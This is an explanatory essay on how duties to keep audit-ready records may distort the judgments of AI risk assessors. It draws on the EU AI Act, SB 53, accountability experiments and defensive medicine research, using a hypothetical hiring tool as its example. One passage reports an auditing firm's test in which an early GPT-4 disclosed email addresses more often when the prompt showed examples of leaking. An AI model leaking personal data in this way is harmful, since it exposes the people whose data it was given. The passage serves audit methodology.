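# How documenting AI risk decisions for auditors can distort them

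## What do AI risk assessors have to write down, and who checks it?

An AI risk assessor judges how dangerous an AI system is and recommends whether to release, change, restrict or stop it. Some assessors work for the companies that build AI, others for organisations that buy it or for governments. More and more of them have to keep audit-ready records, which are written accounts intended to let an outside reviewer check and accept a decision later. Doctors, accountants and aircraft engineers have had similar duties for decades.

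A recurring complaint about those duties is that people who write for a checker start to choose what is easy to defend over what they think will do least harm. Very few researchers have tested whether this happens to AI risk assessors, so most of the evidence comes from other professions. How well that evidence applies to AI risk assessors depends on what they write, who reads it and what the reader can do in response.

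### A hiring tool and its file

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants, and wants to release a new version in Europe in December 2026. It asks one of its reviewers whether the new version may launch. In testing, this version ranked applicants over fifty a little below younger applicants with similar experience. The test data contained few older applicants, so the gap could be due to chance.

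The file a reviewer checks begins as a list of things that could go wrong, with a score for each. For example, in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for public bodies, the team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood of 2 means a chance of 5 to 20 per cent, and a 3 means 20 to 50 per cent. The team also records who owns each risk and whether to avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to carry it, or accept it. The team compares the score with the organisation's risk appetite, which is the level of risk its leaders have agreed to accept.

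Suppose the reviewer puts the chance that the tool disadvantages older applicants at about one in five, and the impact at 4. That likelihood is on the border between bands 2 and 3, so the score is either 8 or 12. If the company's limit is 10, her choice of band determines whether the company can accept the risk as it stands. She can't settle that choice from the evidence, and the toolkit acknowledges that new AI projects have little historical data to go on. Multiplying likelihood by impact also ranks a rare catastrophe (1 × 5 = 5) below a possible event of minor impact (3 × 2 = 6).

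Test results come next, and here too somebody has to decide how to turn a measurement into a verdict. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sets out the steps that the auditing firm Eticas uses. Its example is the risk that an early version of GPT-4 reveals personal data given to it earlier in a conversation. When the prompt included no examples of a model leaking such data, the model disclosed email addresses in 0 per cent of trials. With one example the rate was 51 per cent, and with three it was 84 per cent. Eticas converts those rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, takes the worst, and records a grade of E, the lowest. Averaging the rates would have given 45 per cent and hidden how sharply the protection weakens after even one example. The example is weak evidence about current systems, because the model is old and the figures come from a public benchmark,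 but it shows how much the grade depends on the rule for summarising results. Eticas also does not pool different types of personal data, because pooling dilutes the worst result. The hiring reviewer faces the same choice, because the age gap in her results may disappear if she averages over all applicants.

The assessor writes up the scores, the tests and a recommendation. A colleague outside the product team reads the draft and sends back questions. A manager then signs it, and the file goes into storage. It may stay there unread, or an inspector may ask for it years later.

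### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The four articles that matter most for the file all bind the provider, which here is the company selling the tool.

Article 9 requires a documented risk management system that covers the product's whole life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, adds what it learns once the product is in use, and takes measures until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides, which in the example is the reviewer. The provider must also test the product against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, which would stop the reviewer from seeing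 the age gap before choosing how large a gap to permit.

Article 11 requires the provider to finish the technical documentation before launch and keep it current. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies and allow authorities to assess whether it does. These purposes conflict, because a provider demonstrating compliance makes the case for its product, while authorities assessing compliance also need to know the doubts. The required contents, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, begin with the system's intended purpose, provider and version. They also include its limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes, which gives the provider a place to record doubts.

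Article 12 concerns logs of events that the system, not the reviewer, records automatically while it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to reveal dangerous situations and major changes and to support monitoring after launch. If the age gap the reviewer attributed to chance appears again in live use, the logs can also provide evidence against her conclusion.

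Article 17 brings the other requirements together in a written quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen elements, including test procedures, record-keeping and incident reporting. The thirteenth is an accountability framework that sets out which managers and staff are responsible for each of the others.

None of the four articles binds the hiring company yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

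| Duty | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 11, 12 and 17, for listed uses such as hiring | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models | Apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
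| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | Voluntary |

A tool already lawfully on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until the provider significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because the rules were postponed, the invented company could launch this month and owe none of the four records until its next major redesign. It may well write them anyway, since software is redesigned often and customers ask for them. A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. Once the rules apply, it must document that conclusion before launch, and authorities may ask to see the documentation.

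California's law is already in force but aims at other companies. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier" developers, those that train the most capable general models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law focuses on the development of those models, while other statutes regulate risky uses further down the line. A hiring tool built on someone else's model falls outside it. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement,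 and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Some companies wrote such documents before any law required them, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under SB 53 the developer still decides how to judge risk, but outsiders can now hold it to what it published.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies adopt it voluntarily, often to reassure customers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that it requires companies to assess and treat AI risks through systematic impact assessments. A certifier then examines whether they do. The certificate covers how the company works, not any particular product. It also doesn't settle compliance with Article 17, for which European standards bodies are preparing a separate text, prEN 18286. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes that draft, issued on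 30 October 2025, as turning the article into controls that a company can implement and audit.

### Who reads the file

The reader closest to the reviewer is internal audit, the company's own staff who check other departments. They can return the file, demand more tests or take the matter to the board. They read the file before launch, when the outcome is as uncertain to them as it was to the reviewer, and they have the most direct influence on her standing at work. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other stakeholders do not see internal AI audits as credible or independent, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

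A certifier is an outsider whom the company usually hires. For ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier can withhold or withdraw a certificate, and the company may lose customers as a result. Under the AI Act, some providers will need a "notified body", an outside assessor that a member state has approved. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes how this body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider may not sell the system without the body's approval. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition need a notified body. For a hiring tool, the company will assess its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the reviewer's file before launch.

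A regulator checks later and has stronger powers. That regulator is the European Commission's AI Office if the company built the tool on its own general-purpose model or runs it inside a very large online platform. Otherwise it is usually a national authority. The European Union's 2026 amendments gave AI Office inspectors the power to enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain facts or documents and record their answers. The Office can fine the company for breaches and for supplying incorrect or misleading information. If the company resists, daily penalties can reach 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. The Office has five years from a breach to use these powers, and longer if the breach continues. National bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation through the market regulator, and they would have an obvious interest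 in a tool that ranks older applicants lower.

These penalties fall on the company. The risk to the reviewer herself comes mostly through her employer. An inspector can show her what she wrote and record her answers, and the managers who decide on her promotion will know she wrote it.

Courts read the file when somebody sues. A rejected applicant might claim age discrimination, and a judge can order the company to hand over internal documents and pay damages. Members of the public see much less, mainly what the law makes companies or regulators publish. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks and model reports online, and the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the parties. Journalists can learn more by testing a system from outside. Verma and colleagues cite an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a tool US courts used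 to predict reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour.

### What the records are for

If an assessor keeps no record, other people have nothing to correct. The next reviewer of the hiring tool cannot tell whether anyone looked at age, a manager cannot see that a promised fix never happened, and a rejected applicant has little evidence to support a challenge. Verma and colleagues say that developers in the industry often treat documentation as slow, optional and unnecessary, and they link the resulting gaps to demographic bias in data that auditors never properly examined. Writing down thresholds before testing makes a bad result harder to excuse, and naming an owner for each known risk makes it clear who is responsible for it.

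When EU lawmakers set out to reduce the burden of the AI Act in 2026, they kept all four duties for hiring tools, though they postponed them and let smaller firms use a simplified form. The disagreement now is about what to record, when, and for which reader. The sociologist Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". On that view, expecting a check changes the work before the check happens, possibly for the better.

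### Mistakes, defensive decisions and four distortions

The reviewer can make two kinds of error. One is a missed harm, where she approves the tool and it goes on to cause serious harm, say by keeping qualified older applicants off thousands of shortlists. The other is a false alarm, where she blocks or restricts a tool that would have been safe enough. With the evidence she has, she can reduce one only by increasing the other. A stricter limit on the age gap, for example, will prevent some missed harms but add some false alarms. More test data on older applicants could reduce both.

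A defensive decision is one in which a person chooses an option she believes is worse for the organisation or the public because it protects her. Caution alone does not make a decision defensive, because the definition depends on her beliefs and motive. If the reviewer blocks the launch because she thinks the age gap is real, she may be mistaken, but she is not being defensive. She is being defensive if she thinks the gap is noise, expects the launch to do more good than harm, and blocks it anyway so that she can't be blamed for approving it. Both files could contain the same sentence about insufficient data on older applicants, so an auditor could not tell them apart. Researchers who study defensive decisions have to rely on confidential surveys and experiments.

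Having to keep records might make a risk assessor too cautious. She would then block or restrict tools she thinks are acceptable, which would increase false alarms.

Record-keeping might also make her too lenient. If the file contains every required test and entry, she can approve a tool that privately worries her and defend the decision by showing that she followed the procedure. More harms would then be missed. A study that measured only whether record-keeping makes assessors more cautious on average could find no effect, even if it made them too cautious in some cases and too lenient in others.

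Her verdict may stay the same while she spends less time on testing and more on paperwork. If she spends a week polishing the technical documentation, she can't use that week to collect data on older applicants. Counting approvals and refusals would not reveal this directly, though with weaker evidence she would make more wrong approvals and more wrong refusals.

Finally, she may leave a risk out. She might notice the age gap and mention it to a colleague but never enter it in the workbook, because if she writes it down, somebody can later ask why she accepted it. The template by Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly addresses this by keeping a visible empty slot for any known route to harm that nobody has tested, but this helps only with routes that someone has already listed.

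Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act has no provision for an assessor who trusts her own judgment but writes down something safer to have on record.

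## Why would having to justify a decision change it?

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, point out that a person only has to think an evaluation might happen for this to matter. So the hiring reviewer's file can influence her even if it never leaves storage.

Expecting to have to justify a decision to an auditor could change a decision-maker's interests, so that the best option for the public is no longer the best one for her. It could also change how she thinks, by making her more careful, more stubborn or more willing to agree with whoever will read the file. Simple arithmetic shows how the first effect can arise. Psychologists have studied the second in experiments since the 1970s, nearly all with people who do not assess risks for a living.

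### The assessor's threshold and the public's

If a company restricts an AI system, society loses an amount B through delays and missed benefits, whether or not the system was dangerous. If the company releases the system and it causes serious harm, society loses H. When the probability of harm is p, the average loss from release is p × H. Restriction is therefore right when p × H is greater than B, which means when p is greater than B/H. With hypothetical values of B = 5 and H = 100, the threshold is 5 per cent.

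The assessor's own loss is 0.5 if she restricts a system, perhaps because of a quarrel with the product team, and 50 if she misses a harm, because her name is on the approval. If she considers only these losses, she restricts whenever p is above 0.5/50, or 1 per cent. She will restrict a system with a 3 per cent chance of causing harm, though the public would be better off with it. Restricting it is a false alarm, and if she knows that release would be better, it is also a defensive decision.

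Now suppose that a complete file removes 90 per cent of the blame for a missed harm. The loss she fears falls from 50 to 5, and her threshold rises to 0.5/5, or 10 per cent. She will now approve a system with an 8 per cent chance of causing harm, even though restricting it would be better for society. She was too cautious before and is now too lax, although the evidence and her opinion of it are the same.

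A file that removed 80 per cent of the blame would put her threshold at 0.5/10, or 5 per cent, the same as the public's. Protection from blame can therefore improve decisions when the assessor would otherwise be too afraid. But nobody knows how much blame a real file removes, and the share probably differs between a friendly manager and a hostile court.

These results depend on the ratio between her two losses, so doubling both would leave her threshold unchanged. They also depend on her indifference to everyone else. If she gave society's losses the same weight as her own, her threshold would be 5.5/150, or 3.7 per cent, without a file and 5.5/105, or 5.2 per cent, with the 90 per cent file. Both are close to the right threshold, so a conscientious assessor would distort her decisions much less. The lax result also requires a file that protects her equally well whether or not her judgment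 was sound. An auditor who could tell that the true probability was 8 per cent would have no reason to excuse her.

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make a similar argument about intelligence analysts. They imagine three who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons, but who need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. The analyst who needs the least evidence will miss few weapons programmes but accuse many innocent countries, and the analyst who needs the most will do the opposite. Pressure from superiors can change how much evidence an analyst demands, but it can reduce both kinds of error only if it gives her better information or makes her better at using it.

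They also mention that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. A threshold that low is not necessarily defensive, since in the example above society's own threshold would be 1 per cent if H were 500 instead of 100. When an AI system might cause a catastrophe, an observer who sees only a very cautious decision cannot tell whether the assessor feared the harm or being blamed for it.

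### Ten hours to divide between testing and paperwork

The same assessor has ten hours left before a launch that will go ahead in any case. The system has a 4 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Each hour of testing lowers that chance by 0.3 percentage points, because she finds faults and engineers fix them. Each hour of paperwork leaves the system unchanged but removes 8 per cent of the original blame of 50.

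| Hours of testing and paperwork | Probability of harm | Blame if harm occurs | Her expected blame | Society's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.5% | 30 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 4% | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |

Her verdict is the same in every row. Her expected blame is the probability of harm multiplied by the blame she would get if harm occurred. She minimizes it by spending all ten hours on paperwork, which leaves society with four times the expected harm it would face if she spent them on testing.

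Paperwork is only slightly better for her than testing. She would prefer to test if an hour of paperwork removed less than 7.5 per cent of the blame, or if an hour of testing lowered the risk by more than 0.32 points. She would also prefer to test if each hour of paperwork removed 8 per cent of the remaining blame, because ten hours would then leave 43 per cent of the original blame, and her expected blame would be 0.87. That version may be more realistic, since the first page of a file probably protects her more than the fiftieth.

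Splitting the time equally is the worst choice for her, because a good deal of risk remains after half the testing, and she would still take most of the blame with a half-finished file. This result also depends on assuming that each hour is as useful as the one before. If the first few hours of testing found the worst faults, even a selfish assessor would benefit from doing some.

The largest assumption here is that paperwork does nothing for safety. An assessor who has to list the ways a hiring tool could disadvantage older applicants may think of one she had missed. Experiments on financial auditors' working papers offer some evidence of how often writing has that effect. Finding out how often record-keeping draws effort away from testing would require studying real assessors and their files.

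### Why blame tends to follow the result

In both examples, a missed harm is a hundred times as bad for the assessor as a restriction. One reason to expect a large gap is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles that other people had made. The students were told how each decision turned out, and they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of those who have it. Students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. Those whom the researchers asked said that results should not affect their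 ratings, but the results did.

In the gambles, the students' ratings also depended on what would have happened if the gambler had chosen the other option. People who judge an AI risk assessor can rarely make that comparison. If she approves the hiring tool and it keeps older applicants off shortlists, people can see the harm, but if she blocks it, nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same problem in scoring intelligence forecasts. A warning can look mistaken because it prompted action that prevented the event, and nobody can score a forecast of a policy's effects if the government never adopts the policy.

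This asymmetry favours caution, but a company can also punish a reviewer for restricting a tool, since a delayed launch means lost revenue that managers can see. If her penalty for blocking the tool were 5 instead of 0.5, her threshold would be 5/50, or 10 per cent, even without a file. A file that removed 90 per cent of the blame would then raise it to 5/5, so she would block the tool only if harm were certain. Whether fear of blame makes assessors too cautious or too lax therefore depends partly on how their employers treat those who block tools.

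Undergraduates rating short descriptions are a poor substitute for an inspector with a complete file and time to read it. A good record of what the reviewer knew might weaken outcome bias, since the inspector could judge the decision by that information as well as by its result. It would be fair for such a record to protect the reviewer, but not for her to be protected merely because every box was filled in.

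### The audience she expects and the moment she commits herself

The assessor described so far knows the true probability of harm and calculates from it. Real people have to estimate that probability, and expecting to justify their answer can change how they do so. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested when this expectation makes people conform, when it makes them criticise their own ideas, and when it produces defensive bolstering, which means putting effort into justifying a position they already hold instead of testing it.

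The researchers asked 325 participants about four political issues: capital punishment, affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They told some participants that their answers were confidential. They told the others to expect a recorded discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. In each group, some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale and others did so afterwards.

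Coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A person who mentioned only one side of an issue scored 1, a person who recognised two sides scored 3, and a person who also explained how the two sides related to each other scored 5. These were the average scores:

| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
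| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The participants' thinking was most complex when they did not know the listener's views and had not yet taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues infer that they were trying to anticipate objections from any direction. Once participants had committed themselves, those who expected a discussion wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts. Commitment alone did not have this effect, since those who expected no discussion scored about the same before and after committing.

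Participants who knew the listener's politics shifted their positions towards the listener's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher was more liberal, the average position was 4.80 in private, 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one. Only participants who had written their thoughts first shifted this way. When the researchers adjusted for what people had written, much of the shift disappeared, which suggests that many had persuaded themselves of the listener's view instead of just pretending to share it.

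That finding complicates the idea of a defensive decision, because the expected audience may change what a reviewer believes. A reviewer who expects a cautious auditor might come to see the age gap as alarming, and one who expects an impatient manager might come to see it as noise. Neither would be acting against her own judgment, so a confidential survey about defensive decisions would miss both.

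The effects in this experiment were modest. The highest-scoring group averaged 2.05 out of 7, and participants risked nothing worse than an awkward conversation with a stranger. Political opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment measured how many sides people considered, not how often they were right.

### When reviewers of the research think accountability helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments published up to then to see when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. According to Hall and colleagues, Lerner and Tetlock stressed timing and what people know about their audience. People usually judge better if they learn before deciding that they will have to justify the decision, and if they do not know what the audience would prefer. People who know the audience's preferences tend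 to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and those who learn only after deciding that they must justify the decision look for reasons to support it.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He concluded that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

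*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a larger review, seems more favourable. It covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and reports that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour. It also notes that the findings do not always transfer to public administration.

One explanation for the difference is that experimenters usually create the helpful kind of accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most laboratory participants who had to explain their methods did not know which methods the evaluator considered good. So they looked for an approach that almost anyone would accept, which made them more even-handed. Organisations, however, write their standards down and train newcomers in them. Patil and colleagues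 warn that accountability may then encourage people to conform, even to poor practices. If they are right, the average result of laboratory experiments will overstate the benefits of accountability in the workplace.

Experiments with professionals show both patterns. The research site Accountable Governance describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall and the time they took, and they were not overly influenced by whatever they had read last. Regulators are more like AI risk assessors than most participants in this research are, so the result deserves some weight.

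*Do the Right Thing* reports a less reassuring experiment, in which account, research and creative staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could sometimes lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Advertising staff know well what their clients and colleagues want, and so does a reviewer inside a company that wants to launch a product.

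### How accountability can give irrelevant details more weight

Even careful thought can make a judgment worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of a relevant fact. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, where the average at their university was 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that he was cheerful and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80 per cent of people had rated each of these extra details as useless for predicting grades.

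Half the participants believed their answers were confidential, and the other half expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information. When they had only the study hours, both groups predicted grades about 0.6 points above or below the average, depending on the hours. Irrelevant details reduced that distance to 0.32 points among those who expected no interview. Among those who expected one, it fell to 0.11, so they had nearly stopped using the study hours, the only useful fact they had.

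Their notes show how this happened. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another inferred from his occasional sport that he had plenty of energy, which would help his grades. The pattern was similar when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

When the extra information was relevant, such as Robert's enjoyment of intellectual work, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average, against 0.67), so a simple preference for safe, middling answers does not explain these results. They used more of the information, whether or not it was useful, without getting better at telling the difference. It is also hard to argue that participants relied on the details only because they assumed the researchers had included them for a reason.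 The researchers had told them in the instructions that they might find the information useless, and that in that case they should just predict the average.

Each combination of conditions contained only ten people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the finding suggests a specific risk for audit-ready records. Most of a hiring tool's documentation has little bearing on whether the tool disadvantages older applicants. A reviewer who expects to account for the whole file may take one worrying test result less seriously because it comes with forty pages of reassuring but irrelevant material. If the additional pages contain relevant tests, considering the whole file should help her.

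### Judging the method or judging the result

An employer or auditor can judge people on how they made a decision, which is called process accountability, or on how it turned out, which is called outcome accountability. Under the first, a hiring reviewer would answer for her tests and reasoning, and under the second, for whether older applicants suffered.

According to Patil and colleagues, many psychologists prefer process accountability because people can control their methods but not their luck. These psychologists consider it fairer and less stressful to judge the method, and think doing so gives people some idea of how to improve. Process accountability may also restrain selfishness. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. People who expected to explain how they had decided made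 fewer risky choices that could profit themselves at the other person's expense than people who expected to explain the likely result.

Following a procedure can become an end in itself. Tetlock and Mellers worry that analysts will use up attention persuading superiors that their methods are rigorous when they should be trying to understand the world. They accept that people can also manipulate results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company.

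Tetlock and Mellers use a model from economics to show why staff and employers may disagree about whether to judge work by its method or its results. An analyst's output is y = a + e, where a is her effort and e is luck. Her pay is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus per unit of output. If she is judged only on her method, b is zero and luck doesn't affect her pay. The more luck matters, the more a cautious analyst will want to be paid this way. The employer's interest is less clear, because it wants to reward skill rather than luck but may also want to pass responsibility for mistakes down to its staff. Serious harm from an AI system is rare and partly due to chance, so assessors have good reason to prefer being judged on method, whether or not that leads to better decisions.

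*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative test, a ten-month study of 1,850 people who forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. All the forecasters first took the same 90-minute course on good forecasting methods. The researchers then told one group that they would be judged only on accuracy, another that they would be judged only on the quality of their method, and a third that they would be judged on both equally.

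Scoring the method was difficult, as it is for any auditor. Half the score came from measures of activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included and how many news stories they opened. These habits had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in a person's probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When they averaged each group's forecasts, the group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the group judged on method scored 0.330, and the group judged on both scored 0.297. The gap was wider for questions later in the tournament. Among individuals, it was much smaller, at about 0.02.

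The researchers also showed the written reasons to other forecasters. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations from the group judged on method, compared with 8.2 per cent from the group judged on accuracy. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The group judged on method therefore wrote more convincing explanations, though its own forecasts were slightly worse. An auditor who used the written reasons to decide whose judgment to trust would have leaned towards that group.

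Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters accountable for accuracy did far better than those accountable for nothing, scoring 0.282 against 0.411 (lower is better). This evidence is weaker because the two groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters received no training or feedback. Lack of training probably does not explain the gap, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.269.

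Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When they separated the tasks by complexity, outcome accountability led to better performance on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks, by about one standard deviation. Assessing an AI system is surely a complex task.

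That split rests on six experiments with complex tasks and three with simple ones, and results varied widely within both sets. The researchers also classed inventing ideas for a new product as a simple task, which not everyone would. The group sizes in their list of experiments add up to 1,362 people, not the 1,080 they report, apparently because one entry repeats another's figures. The analysis gives some reason to doubt that judging the method is always better, but it is too weak to settle which approach an AI company should choose.

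### Which of these conditions an AI audit meets

The hiring reviewer learns before she decides that somebody may check her decision, and knowing this in advance tends to improve judgment. She loses that advantage after the launch, when she has to keep the technical documentation current and so revises the case for a product she has already approved. Participants in the 1989 experiment became more one-sided under similar conditions. The same could happen before launch if she tells the product team her verdict and then writes the file.

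She also knows much of what her readers will look for, because the law and the published standards set it out. Patil and colleagues would expect her to conform, which is useful for some entries, since a reviewer who copies a sound test procedure is less likely to forget a step. But the law leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so she can't just look up whether the age gap matters. She might think harder about it if she doesn't know the inspector's views, and less hard if the manager she sees every week plainly wants to launch.

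A reader can judge only her method until there is an incident or a complaint, when her results start to count. So she has little chance to learn as the forecasters did, from more than a hundred questions over ten months, each with a clear answer. She may approve a few versions a year, wait years for a discrimination claim, and never find out what a version she blocked would have done. Her employer will mostly hear about the bad results, and outcome bias will then count against her even if she judged the evidence well.

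## What does defensive medicine show?

Doctors have long worked in conditions like the hiring reviewer's. They make uncertain judgments and write them down, knowing that a lawyer may read the notes years later if a patient comes to harm. Some respond by practicing defensive medicine. Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012), in *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, define this as ordering tests, procedures and visits, or avoiding high-risk patients and procedures, mainly to reduce the risk of a malpractice claim (a lawsuit over negligent care).

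Assurance behaviour means ordering more than the patient needs. For example, a doctor might send someone with an ordinary headache for a brain scan so that nobody can later ask why she didn't. Avoidance behaviour means turning away a patient or declining to do a procedure, as when a surgeon won't operate on a frail man who would probably benefit.

A decision is defensive only if the person making it believes she is choosing the worse option. A doctor who orders a scan mainly for legal protection may still think it slightly better for the patient than no scan. Figures for defensive medicine will therefore include some choices that doctors considered reasonable.

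### What doctors report about themselves

The best-known figure comes from a 2005 study by Studdert and colleagues, who surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with high and rising liability costs, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. According to Asher and colleagues, 93 per cent reported practising defensive medicine. A 2023 meta-analysis by Zheng and colleagues gives a pooled figure of 75.8 per cent for physicians worldwide. Yılmaz Başer, Başer and colleagues (2026) cite that figure in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, alongside their own survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye.

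Asher and colleagues telephoned a random sample of Israeli specialists in 2008, and about half of those they approached took part. When asked directly whether they practised defensive medicine to avoid complaints and lawsuits, 60 per cent said yes. Asked more specific questions, 59 per cent said they performed more tests for this reason, 50 per cent referred patients to consultants unnecessarily, and 12 per cent prescribed more drugs than the patient needed. Avoidance was rarer, with 17 per cent avoiding certain procedures and 7 per cent having stopped practising or given up high-risk procedures.

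Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defensive healthcare practice* that answers like these depend on the wording of the question. A doctor who once ordered a needless blood test and a doctor who does so every day can both truthfully say yes. Doctors may also say yes because they resent lawyers, or no because they regard the practice as unprofessional.

### Hospitals where some patients cannot sue

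To learn how much the threat of lawsuits changes care, a researcher would ideally remove the threat for some patients and keep it for others. US federal law does something similar in the military health system, which covers service members, retirees and their families.

| Patient | In a military hospital | In a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
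| Dependant or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate how immunity from lawsuits affects hospital care. Their method is described in *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, the research organisation that issued an early version of the study. Frakes and Gruber had records from 2003 to 2013 on nearly 12 million people and concentrated on inpatients, whose care carries more legal risk.

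They compared service members in military hospitals, who could not sue, with service members in civilian hospitals, who could. Because the two kinds of hospital may also differ in equipment, staffing and habits, they measured the gap between military and civilian hospitals for dependants and retirees, who could sue in both. Immunity cannot explain that gap, so subtracting it from the service members' gap leaves an estimate of the effect of immunity.

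In an invented example, a service member's stay costs $8,800 in a military hospital and $10,000 in a civilian one, while a dependant's costs $9,300 and $10,000. The dependant's $700 gap comes from something about military hospitals that lowers costs whether or not the patient can sue. The service member's gap is $1,200, and immunity accounts for the other $500, or 5 per cent of the civilian cost.

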